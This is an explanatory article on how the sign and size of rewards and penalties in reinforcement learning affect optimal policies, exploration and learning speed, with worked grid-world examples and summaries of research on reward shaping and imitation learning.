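# Rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning: how their balance affects exploration, learning speed and behaviour

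## What rewards and penalties mean to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a higher total. Researchers call the number a reward whatever its sign, and they call a negative reward a penalty. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, walking robots and language models this way. Whoever sets up the task chooses the numbers, and can often encourage the same behaviour with either positive or negative rewards. For example, a robot could gain a point for every second it stays upright or lose a point when it falls.

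*Agents*, a manual page for Unity's toolkit for training video game characters, advises that positive rewards often shape behaviour better than negative ones, and that excessive penalties can leave an agent without "any meaningful behavior". The same page also recommends a penalty of 0.05 for every step in which an agent has not finished its task, to make it finish quickly. All three of the manual's worked examples include penalties too, usually −1 for falling off something. The advice can therefore hardly be about the minus sign alone, and whether it holds depends on what the penalty is for, what the agent can do to avoid it, and how the learning algorithm uses the number.

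### A row of five squares

One of Unity's examples is a grid with a goal and a pit. A simpler version has a single row, with the pit at the left end, the goal at the right end, and squares 1, 2 and 3 between them. The agent's position is its *state*, and in each state it has two *actions*, left and right. The agent receives +1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the pit, and either one ends the episode. Every other move earns 0.

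The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, usually written γ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from square 1 straight to the goal collects 0, 0 and 1, and the final 1 is multiplied by 0.9 twice, so the return is 0.81. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, often a set of probabilities. A *Q-value* is the agent's estimate of the return from taking some action in some state and acting well afterwards. In square 1 the correct Q-values are 0.81 for right and −1 for left. In square 3 they are 1 for right and 0.81 for left, since a step the wrong way only delays the goal. The optimal policy is to go right in every square.

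A new agent has none of these figures, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Researchers call this *exploration*. A common method is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. The agent learns different things from rewards and penalties as it explores. If it happens to reach the goal, it has found something worth repeating, but if it falls into the pit, it has only ruled out one move and still doesn't know where the goal is. This difference hardly matters in a corridor with two directions, but it might matter a great deal in a large maze.

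### Two ways of learning from the number

One family of methods learns Q-values and derives the policy from them. After each move, the agent calculates a new estimate, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the state it reached, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update closes half the gap. One fall into the pit lowers the estimate for "left in square 1" to −0.5, and a second lowers it to −0.75. Reaching the goal once raises "right in square 3" to 0.5. On the next run, moving from square 2 to square 3 raises "right in square 2" to 0.225, so the effect of the goal's reward spreads backwards one state at a time. The agent then prefers the action with the highest estimate, whether the estimates are above or below zero, so it chooses −2 over −3 just as it chooses 3 over 2.

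Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The agent acts, observes the return, and compares it with a baseline, which is the return it expected. The return minus the baseline is the *advantage*. The update makes the actions taken more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An agent that expected −3 and got −1 has an advantage of +2, so its actions become more likely even though they were penalised. Because probabilities must add up to one, making an action less likely makes some others more likely, but a negative advantage does not show which of the others are better. PPO, which Unity's manual describes, is a widely used policy-gradient method.

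### "Negative reinforcement" has two meanings

The field took the word "reinforcement" from the psychology of animal learning, where to reinforce a behaviour is to make it more frequent. Positive reinforcement does this by adding something pleasant, and negative reinforcement does it by taking away something unpleasant. For example, a rat that can switch off an electric shock by pressing a lever will press the lever more. Punishment, by contrast, makes a behaviour less frequent.

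Machine-learning researchers often use "negative reinforcement" for any learning from penalties, which a psychologist would call punishment. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies language models that earn +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and uses the phrase for learning from the −1. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it the same way and explains that training lowers the model's scores for the pieces of text that appear in wrong solutions, which indirectly raises the scores of the alternatives.

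A penalty can either punish an action or reinforce the action that ends it. In another of Unity's examples, the agent loses 0.005 at every step until it reaches a goal square, and loses 1 if it falls off the playing surface. The larger penalty punishes falling, while the per-step penalty works more like the shock in the rat's cage, because reaching the goal makes it stop.

The sign a designer gives a reward can also change before the update. When a separate reward model scores a language model's answers, as in training from human feedback, the software often subtracts the batch's average score from each answer's score. Three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have an average of 0.7, so the last one enters the update as −0.3. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* avoids this problem by scoring right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. The average of such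 a batch always lies between −1 and +1, so subtracting it cannot make a right answer's reward negative or a wrong answer's positive.

### Adding the same number to every reward

If signs are so fluid, a designer might hope to turn penalties into rewards simply by adding a constant to everything. In a task that never ends, this does nothing to the optimal policy. Add b to every reward, and every return grows by

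b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, adding b = −1 to every reward lowers every Q-value by 10. As Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, this doesn't change which action is best, and neither does multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. An endless task with only penalties can therefore have the same solution as one with only rewards.

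The argument fails when the agent can influence when the episode ends. With n steps left, the shift adds b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return, and n depends on what the agent does. If 2 is subtracted from every reward in the row of squares, an agent in square 1 gets −3 by jumping into the pit, which takes one step, and −4.61 by walking to the goal, which takes three. Jumping into the pit is therefore the best choice. If 0.2 is added to every reward instead, an agent in square 3 gets 1.2 by entering the goal but 2 by pacing between squares 2 and 3 forever. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) state in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that a large enough subtraction makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, and a large enough addition makes it optimal to prolong it.

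### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers more often guide an agent with extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, than add one constant to every reward. Shaping can also change which behaviour is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle on a track of four positions, with a penalty of 1 per move, a reward of 100 for the final move to the goal, and no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, without limit, so it does better never to reach the goal. A similar problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish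 it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football-playing robot whose accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs its reward for scoring.

In these cases the designer had, if anything, been too sparing with penalties. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to put that right in general. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add the extra reward

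F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. If the four positions on Klassen's track have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 3 extra, but a move back now loses 3 extra. Going forward and back totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two moves without shaping.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards add up to

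[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

When the shaping rewards are added up along a path, every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. This leaves a term for where the path started, which the agent can no longer change, and a term for where it stopped. The second term shrinks to zero in an endless discounted task but not in a task that ends. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which uses this kind of shaping, warns that the leftover term depends on the path taken and would bias the policy. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes this term. All policies then lose the same Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change. Shaping also lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the best action remains the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

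Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the transformations of a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

This also explains the problem with subtracting a constant. De Asis and colleagues show that subtracting b from every reward is potential-based shaping with the same potential, b/(1 − γ), in every state, except that the terminal state must have a potential of zero. The last step must therefore subtract b/(1 − γ) rather than b. In the row of squares, with b = 2, this means subtracting 20 on entering either the pit or the goal. The jump into the pit then gives −21 and the walk to the goal −19.19. Both are 20 below their original values, so the walk is again the better choice. The end of an episode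 is like a state where the agent stays for ever and receives rewards of zero, and a consistent shift has to subtract b from those rewards too.

### Which policy is best, how the agent searches, and what an update does

The discussion so far concerns only which policy is optimal, which depends on the rewards and the rules of the task, not on the learning algorithm. It doesn't explain how the agent searches for that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that researchers have established when reward shaping preserves the optimal policy, but know much less about when it makes that policy easier to find.

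Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by the potentials. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the learner would then only have to learn values of zero. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the effective initial estimates. Subtracting one is like starting with estimates that are too high, which draws the agent towards actions it has not tried. Two reward schemes with the same optimal policy can therefore lead an agent to visit quite different states while it learns.

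The effect of a single update on the policy can also depend on details of the software. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks against an intruder. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so no agent could gain by ending early, and adding a constant to every reward did not change the optimal policy. On a network of ten machines, they compared a scheme that gave +1 for each step with no machine compromised and 0 for any other step with one that gave 0 and −1. In the simplest version, with the intruder moving first, both schemes reached the best possible result in all 25 training runs. A reward of +1 per safe machine and a penalty of 1 per compromised machine also gave similar results, averaging 1.49 and 1.57 compromised machines, though the reward did slightly better in five of the six set-ups they tried.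 The result was far worse, at 6.15 machines, when the only signal was a penalty for losing the entire network. A defender incurs that penalty less often as it improves, so it has less to learn from.

Bates and colleagues then tried a wider range of shifts, and this time performance suffered. To keep learning stable, the standard implementation of PPO caps the size of each update, and a single cap covers both the policy and the network's estimates of how good each state is. Those estimates start near zero, so a shift that moves their targets far away produces large errors. Correcting these errors takes up most of the capped update, and the policy barely changes. When Bates and colleagues gave the two parts separate networks and separate caps, and retuned some settings, sign was no longer the main factor, although the largest downward shift still did worse in the hardest set-up.

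The strain on the learner was still measurable in the repaired version, as the ratio of the size of the value corrections to that of the policy corrections. This ratio was 4.3 with the original reward, 5.7 when every reward was lowered by 0.5, and 7.7 when every reward was raised by 0.5. A developer who saw this problem after introducing penalties might well have concluded that penalties do not work, even though making all the rewards more positive would have put at least as much strain on the learner.

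## A grid world with a cost for every step: when the agent hurries, waits or ends the episode

Subtracting 2 from every reward in the row of squares was enough to make the pit the better destination. Smaller amounts have subtler effects, and a slightly larger grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows them well. Its main ingredient is a *step cost*, a penalty for every step until the episode ends, whatever the agent does. In a set of university lecture notes, Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through the policies that are best at different step costs. Gao draws the grid like this, which is the textbook's version upside down (the letters are only labels):

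| A (start) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | wall | F | −1 |
| G | H | I | +1 |

The episode ends when the agent enters the goal, worth +1, or the pit, worth −1. The agent can try to move in any of four directions. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. In the standard version, each step gives a reward of −0.04, and Gao's calculations use no discounting.

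### From taking no risks to jumping into the pit

When the step cost is below about 0.022, the best policy takes no risks. In D, directly above the pit, the agent keeps moving up into the outer wall until it slips sideways to C. In F it pushes against the inner wall in the same way. From C it walks back through the start and all the way round to the goal.

The figure of 0.022 comes from the situation in D. Each push against the wall has a 0.1 chance of taking the agent to C, so it needs ten moves on average. If it tries to go left instead, it reaches C with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.1 and falls into the pit with probability 0.1. That takes only 1.1 moves on average, but it ends in the pit one time in nine. Waiting for a slip therefore costs about 8.9 extra moves. The cautious walk from C to the goal takes 10.3 moves on average, so with a step cost of c, being in C is worth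 1 − 10.3c, and falling into the pit instead loses 2 − 10.3c. Waiting is better as long as

8.9c < (2 − 10.3c) / 9,

which holds when c is below 0.022.

At the standard cost of 0.04 per step, waiting loses too much reward, so the agent now goes left in D and down in F despite the risk of falling. It still avoids F if it can. In C, Gao calculates a value of 0.651 for going left, the long way round, and 0.632 for going down past the pit.

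With a step penalty between 0.085 and 0.428, the agent takes the short route from C, past the pit. The higher penalty changes what the agent does if it slips onto the top row, but not its first move from the start. Both routes from A to the goal are five moves long and only one passes the pit, so the agent gains nothing by taking the risky one.

Above a cost of about 1.63, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is the pit. The pit is four moves from the start and the goal is five, so the agent goes along the top row into the pit. In Gao's solution it still heads for the goal from F, but above a cost of about 1.65 the pit is the better choice from there too. Gao's ranges have gaps between them, where the best policy is a mixture of the policies of the neighbouring ranges.

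If every step earns a reward instead, the agent never leaves. In most squares it can move in any direction, but in D it has to go up, and in F and I it has to go left, because any other move could take it through an exit by accident.

If a designer wants one particular policy in every square, only a fairly small share of reward functions will work. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for this grid, with values between −1 and 1. Only 5,000 (0.05%) made the intended policy optimal.

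### How large is too large?

Without the slips, the critical step cost is easy to calculate. Suppose the goal is five moves away, the pit is one move away, and every move costs c. Walking to the goal gives a total reward of 1 − 5c, and jumping into the pit gives −1 − c. Jumping into the pit therefore gives the higher total when c is greater than 0.5.

In general, the critical cost is the difference in value between the two exits divided by the difference in distance. A step cost that works in a small level of a game can therefore fail in a larger one. With exits worth +1 and −1, the penalty of 0.05 per step that Unity's manual recommends would make the pit the better choice if the goal were more than 40 moves further away than the pit, though a larger penalty for the pit would raise that limit.

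A similar calculation applies to rewards for staying alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of r at every step forever adds up to r / (1 − 0.99) = 100r. If the agent stands next to an exit worth 1, staying in the grid is therefore better whenever r is greater than 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. Without discounting, any positive reward adds up to infinity, which is why Gao's agent never leaves when r is positive.

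In all these cases the unwanted behaviour is the optimal policy, so more training will not remove it, and a better learning algorithm will only find it sooner. To remove it, the designer has to change the rewards or the rules for ending the episode.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

In a game that became a popular illustration of this problem on the Chinese web, a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second without catching a sheep. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to end its life by running into the rock. Many Chinese readers saw their own working lives in the story, which reached English readers through the ChinAI newsletter's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a summary of an article from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan.

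The evidence for the story is fairly thin. There seems to be no research paper, only a press report and comments from one of the designers, who goes by Sdust. According to ChinAI, Sdust said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that with more of it the wolf did eventually learn to catch the sheep. That explanation makes this a different case from the grid with a high step penalty.

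The numbers make this plausible. A 20-second chase loses 2 points, so if the wolf succeeds with probability p, the chase earns 10p − 2 on average. That is better than the −1 for running into the rock if the wolf catches a sheep more than one time in ten. The time penalty therefore encouraged the wolf to end the episode only because it was still bad at the task. But a wolf that always runs into the rock gets no practice at chasing, so it may stay bad at it for a long time.

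A designer who sees an agent end its episodes early should therefore work out whether competent behaviour would earn more than quitting. If it would, as was probably the case for the wolf, the problem lies in how the agent searches. If it would earn less, the agent is right to quit under the rewards it was given, and the problem lies in those rewards.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The same incentives can appear when nobody has chosen a step cost. In *adversarial imitation learning*, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a reward function written by a designer. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives more reward when its behaviour looks like the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to keep learning to tell the two apart.

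Researchers have commonly turned D into a reward in one of two ways:

r = −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or

r = log D, which is never positive.

Both formulas increase with D, but because D lies between 0 and 1, the first is always positive and the second always negative. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and gives D = 0.5 for everything. The agent then receives a reward of 0.69 at every step under the first formula and a penalty of 0.69 under the second. These are the same constant step rewards and penalties as in the grid, and they contain no information about the expert.

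Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well an agent could do with such an uninformative reward. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad position. With the positive formula and D fixed at 0.5, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and beat an agent that had learned by directly copying the expert's actions. The robot earned more reward the longer it stayed upright, and staying upright is a large part of hopping.

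The positive formula did badly when the task was to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a block, or to push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive formula, the arm completely failed to learn from 600 demonstrations by people wearing virtual-reality headsets.

Even a perfect discriminator would not solve this. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider one that pays R for every expert action and nothing for any other. An agent one move from the goal can finish and collect R. It can also make a wrong move, which earns nothing, then a right one, which earns R, and carry on alternating. The second plan is worth

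γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At the usual value of 0.99 it is almost 50R.

### Three attempts to correct the sign

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the problem to the zero rewards that implicitly follow the end of an episode, which are also why adding a constant to every reward is unsafe. They had the discriminator learn a reward for the end state too. If experts finish the task and the agent does not, the discriminator classifies the end state as expert behaviour and gives it a high reward. With this change, the robot arm learned both tasks quickly.

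This correction treats all endings alike, which is a weakness if an episode can end in failure as well as success. Jena and colleagues compared it with other rewards in five small grid tasks. The first two end only at the goal: crossing an empty room, and finding a key to a locked door. The other three can also end in failure. In one, the agent has to open the red door out of four, and opening any door ends the episode. In another, it has to open a red door before a blue one, and the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still shut. In the last, it has to reach a goal without touching lava. Every agent except those with D fixed had 1,000 expert runs to learn from. The table shows the share of test runs in which the agent completed the task.

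| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Method of Kostrikov and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The always-positive reward failed in every environment, and its agents kept going until the time limit. The always-negative reward worked perfectly when reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In the empty room it didn't need demonstrations, because a flat penalty, the same at every step, is enough to send an agent to the only exit. With four doors, the flat penalty made the agent open the nearest door, which is the red one about a quarter of the time.

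With an always-negative reward, the agent still succeeded in 83% to 93% of Jena and colleagues' runs once the discriminator had learned from the experts, so the demonstrations overcame most of the incentive to quit early. Jena and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such a reward fails when an episode can end in several ways. With the positive formula, the reward's incentive prevailed whatever the demonstrations showed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* did worse than the plain negative reward on all three harder tasks, although Jena and colleagues tested their own variant of it with a different learning algorithm.

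Their preferred reward, in the last row, is the sum of the other two formulas. It is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below 0.5, so the agent gains reward by acting like the expert and loses reward by doing anything else. An agent that alternates between right and wrong moves is now penalized for the wrong ones. This reward came first or tied for first in every task, but each entry is based on only three training runs, so its lead over the negative reward with four doors means little.

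Early in training, this reward is biased towards penalties. An untrained agent is easy to tell apart from an expert, so D is low almost everywhere and the agent rarely receives the positive rewards that the formula can also give. At D = 0.1, for example, the reward is −2.2 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents trained with this formula often learn to finish early to avoid the penalties. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) likewise warns that when an episode can end in several ways, excessive penalties can lead the agent to take the shortest way out instead of finishing the task.

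The developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of training, recommend a blunter solution, which is to give every episode the same length. A constant reward or penalty then no longer favours any action. By default, the library does not run adversarial imitation on episodes of varying length. The developers' reason is that in two standard benchmarks an algorithm can succeed by learning only the sign of the reward. In MountainCar the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant penalty is enough to teach the task. Any constant reward is enough in CartPole, where the episode ends when a pole falls over. An algorithm that happens to have the right sign built in can look better than one that has learned more from the expert. Giving the end state its own reward doesn't solve this problem, because it only lets all algorithms exploit the episode's ending equally.

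### Traps that do not end the episode

The pit in the grid attracts the agent because it stops the step cost. A robot that has fallen down a staircase, however, may be unable to reach its goal but still incur the cost of every step. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied traps such as staircases and steep slopes, in tasks where arriving matters more than arriving quickly. They proved that with step costs and no discounting, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. With discounting, this guarantee disappears whether the designer uses step costs or a reward at the goal.

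A robot can take one of two routes to its goal. The safe route takes ten moves. The risky one takes two, but half the time the robot falls into a trap and never gets out. With a cost of 1 per step and no discounting, the safe route costs 10 and the risky one has an infinite expected cost, because the step costs never end for a trapped robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of step costs adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The safe route then costs 6.5 and the risky one 5.95, so the robot should take the risky route. Replacing the step cost with a reward of 1 at the goal leads to the same choice, since the safe route is worth 0.39 and the risky one 0.45.

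The two schemes agree because discounting makes both depend on the average of γⁿ, where n is the number of moves to the goal and a trap counts as infinitely many. As n grows, γⁿ falls steeply at first and then levels off, so an agent that maximises the average gains more from the chance of a very short trip than it loses from an equal chance of a very long one. For example, with γ = 0.9, an even gamble between 2 and 18 moves gives an average of 0.48, while a certain 10 moves gives 0.35. Koenig and Liu describe such an agent as optimistic in the face of uncertainty. A designer who adds discounting only to keep the sums finite might therefore end up with a robot that takes risks on the stairs. As a remedy, Koenig and Liu propose deleting selected states from the problem before an ordinary planner solves it.

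The guarantee for undiscounted step costs only helps if some plan is certain to succeed. If every plan risks ending in a trap where the cost continues, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them. If the trap costs nothing, the plan with the lowest expected cost can be one that rarely reaches the goal. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with three plans. Two reach the goal with probability 0.95, at expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The third reaches it with probability 0.05, but its first action earns a reward of 1, so its expected cost is −0.9, the lowest of the three.

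Teichteil-Königsbuch proposes choosing the plans with the highest chance of success, then using cost to decide among them, counting only the runs that reach the goal. This can give too much weight to success. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado give the example of crossing a river, where this rule makes the agent walk 10,000 metres to be certain of success, whatever the walk costs. *Tiered Reward* (2022) starts from the reward function instead. It ranks outcomes by preference and describes a class of rewards whose optimal policies are provably Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better by that ranking.

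## Searching for an unknown goal: a reward at the end or a penalty for every step

A step cost can also change how an agent searches for a goal whose position it doesn't know, even if the best route stays the same. Around 1990, results on such searches seemed contradictory. Steven Whitehead had proved that a Q-learning agent may need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the number of states, while other researchers reported agents that found their goals quickly. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change in how the designer sets up the task can determine whether the search is exponentially long or quick.

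Designers commonly use one of two schemes. With a goal reward, the agent receives +1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. With a step penalty, it receives −1 for every move until it reaches the goal. The shortest route is best under both schemes, but the goal reward needs a discount factor below 1, because without discounting a route of 500 moves would earn the same total as a route of five.

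### Why the agent stops repeating itself

This example again uses a row of five squares, with the start in square 1, the goal in square 5 and no pit. In square 1 the agent can only move forward. In squares 2, 3 and 4 it can move forward or jump back to square 1, but it doesn't know beforehand which action does what. All its Q-values start at zero, and it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Because nothing in this task is random, each update can replace the old estimate completely instead of moving it halfway to the new one.

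With the goal reward, the agent learns nothing from its mistakes until it first reaches the goal. A jump back from square 2, for example, earns 0 and leads to a square where the best estimate is 0, so the new estimate is also 0. Every Q-value therefore stays at zero, and all actions tie. If the software always breaks ties the same way, the agent may go back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. If it breaks them at random, the agent has to choose forward three times in a row by luck to reach the goal.

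Koenig (1997) calculates in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that this random walk takes 3·2ⁿ⁻² − 2 moves on average in a row of n squares, which is 22 moves for five squares and 786,430 for twenty. Even then, the agent has learned only that the last move was good. In the next episode, it has to reach square 4 by chance again before the reward can spread further back.

With a step cost of 1 and no discounting, the estimates change from the first move. Moving forward from square 1 gets a value of −1 + 0 = −1. If the agent then jumps back from square 2, that action gets a value of −1 + (−1) = −2, so when the agent returns to square 2, it prefers the untried action, which still has a value of 0. The table shows the Q-values if the agent chooses the wrong action at every tie.

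| Moves so far | 1: forward | 2: forward | 2: back | 3: forward | 3: back | 4: forward | 4: back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| 13 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The agent jumps back once from each square and then moves on, reaching the goal after 13 moves. The penalty only lowers the estimated values of actions the agent has already tried. It is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about where the goal is.

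In a longer row the agent does repeat some mistakes, because the estimates for moving forward also fall and can tie with those for jumping back. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons trace a six-square version in which the agent jumps back from square 2 twice and needs 21 moves, compared with an average of 46 for a random walk.

### How long the search can take

The final Q-values in the table add up to −13, and the agent has made 13 moves. This is not a coincidence. Write U(s) for the highest Q-value in state s. The agent always picks an action with the value U(s), and the update replaces that value with −1 + U(s′), where s′ is the next state. The sum of all the Q-values therefore changes by

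−1 + U(s′) − U(s).

The sum minus the U of the agent's current state therefore falls by exactly 1 with every move. The sum and U are both zero at the start, and U is zero again at the goal, so when the agent arrives, the sum is minus the number of moves it has made.

The Q-values also cannot fall below their true values, because they start above them and each update uses an estimate that is either too high or exactly right. The agent can therefore make no more moves than the sum of the true values of all the actions, ignoring their minus signs. In the row of twenty squares, the forward moves contribute 190 to this sum and the jumps back contribute 360, so the search takes at most 550 moves with the step penalty, compared with an average of 786,430 with the goal reward.

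The same reasoning gives a general limit on the length of the search. If no two actions in a state lead to the same place, n states have at most about n² actions, and the shortest route to the goal starting with any of these actions takes at most n moves. The number of moves in the search therefore grows no faster than n³. This assumes that every action has a fixed result, that the agent can reach the goal from every state and recognise which state it is in, and that each update completely replaces the old estimate.

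In the worst case, any method that starts without knowing what its actions do needs on the order of n³ moves to find the goal, where n is the number of states. Koenig and Simmons describe a state space in which any such method may need n³/6 − n/6 moves, because the agent may have to try every wrong action once and walk back each time. An agent that builds a map as it explores can still need far fewer moves in particular cases. In one of their examples with 101 states, plain Q-learning may need 62,475 moves, while a version with a map needs at most 3,974.

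The exponential figure for the goal reward is also a worst case. It arises only when mistakes take the agent far from the goal or are easier to make than to undo. When the agent can reverse every move, as in most mazes and sliding puzzles, even inefficient search methods do reasonably well. Koenig knew of no real application that resembled the row with jumps back, although a game that restarts the level after every error is somewhat similar.

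### The starting estimates matter as much as the sign

The goal reward works just as well if the Q-values start at 1 instead of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first move forward then gets a value of 0.9, and the first jump back gets 0.81. Both are below 1, so untried actions again look better than those the agent has tried. Koenig proves that the n³ limit holds for this version too. A longer article, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996), presents the two changes as alternatives, so a designer can either penalise every action or raise the starting values.

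A short calculation covers both cases. Suppose every Q-value starts at x and the agent receives r for a move to a state where it has tried nothing yet. The estimate for that move becomes r + γx. This is lower than x, so that the agent looks for something new, when

r < (1 − γ)x, or equivalently x > r / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side of the second version is the value of receiving r at every step forever. If the starting estimates are higher than that, the estimate for each action falls as the agent tries it, and the agent turns to untried actions. Researchers call this *optimistic initialisation*. Starting estimates of zero are optimistic when the reward at each step is −1, neutral when it is 0 and pessimistic when it is positive. In the pessimistic case, the first action the agent tries looks better than the rest, so the agent tends to repeat it.

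A penalty for every step doesn't encourage exploration if the Q-values start low enough. If γ = 0.9 and every Q-value starts at −20, a move with a penalty of 1 gets a new value of −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. The agent then prefers that move to any it hasn't tried, even though the move has only brought a penalty. The penalty also has to apply equally to all moves, because penalizing only exploratory moves discourages the search.

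Random outcomes also weaken the argument. A few unlucky tries can push the estimate for a good action below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never try it again. Koenig notes that researchers call this "sticking", and that agents in such tasks usually also need to take some random actions. The n³ limit doesn't cover tasks with random outcomes. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online history of proofs about how much experience agents need, lists the 1993 result first, then methods with guarantees for these tasks. One of them, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, makes the optimism explicit by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the rewards the agent has observed.

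### Sixty squares in a row

Sowerby and colleagues tested the two schemes on a row of 60 squares with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The agent could move left or right, and the discount factor was 0.95. They also tried combining the two, with −1 for every step and +1 at the goal. The agent learned at a similar speed with the step penalty and the combination, and more slowly with the goal reward alone.

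A random walk needs about 3,500 moves on average to reach the far end of this row. With a penalty for every step, the kind of learner that Koenig analysed needs fewer than 200, even if it breaks every tie in the wrong direction. The difference between the schemes isn't exponential here because no move sends the agent back to the start.

Sowerby and colleagues attribute the difference in learning speed to the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If the gap is small, a small error in the estimated values can make the wrong action look best. The gaps were 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the step penalty and 0.0509 for the two combined.

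These figures are for the start of the row, 59 moves from the goal. At that distance, discounting multiplies a reward by 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. With only the goal reward, wasting one move reduces the discounted reward by 5%, a loss of 0.0024. With only the step penalty, a wasted move adds another penalty of 1 at the end of the route, which discounting reduces to a loss of 0.0485. When the two are combined, the agent loses both amounts.

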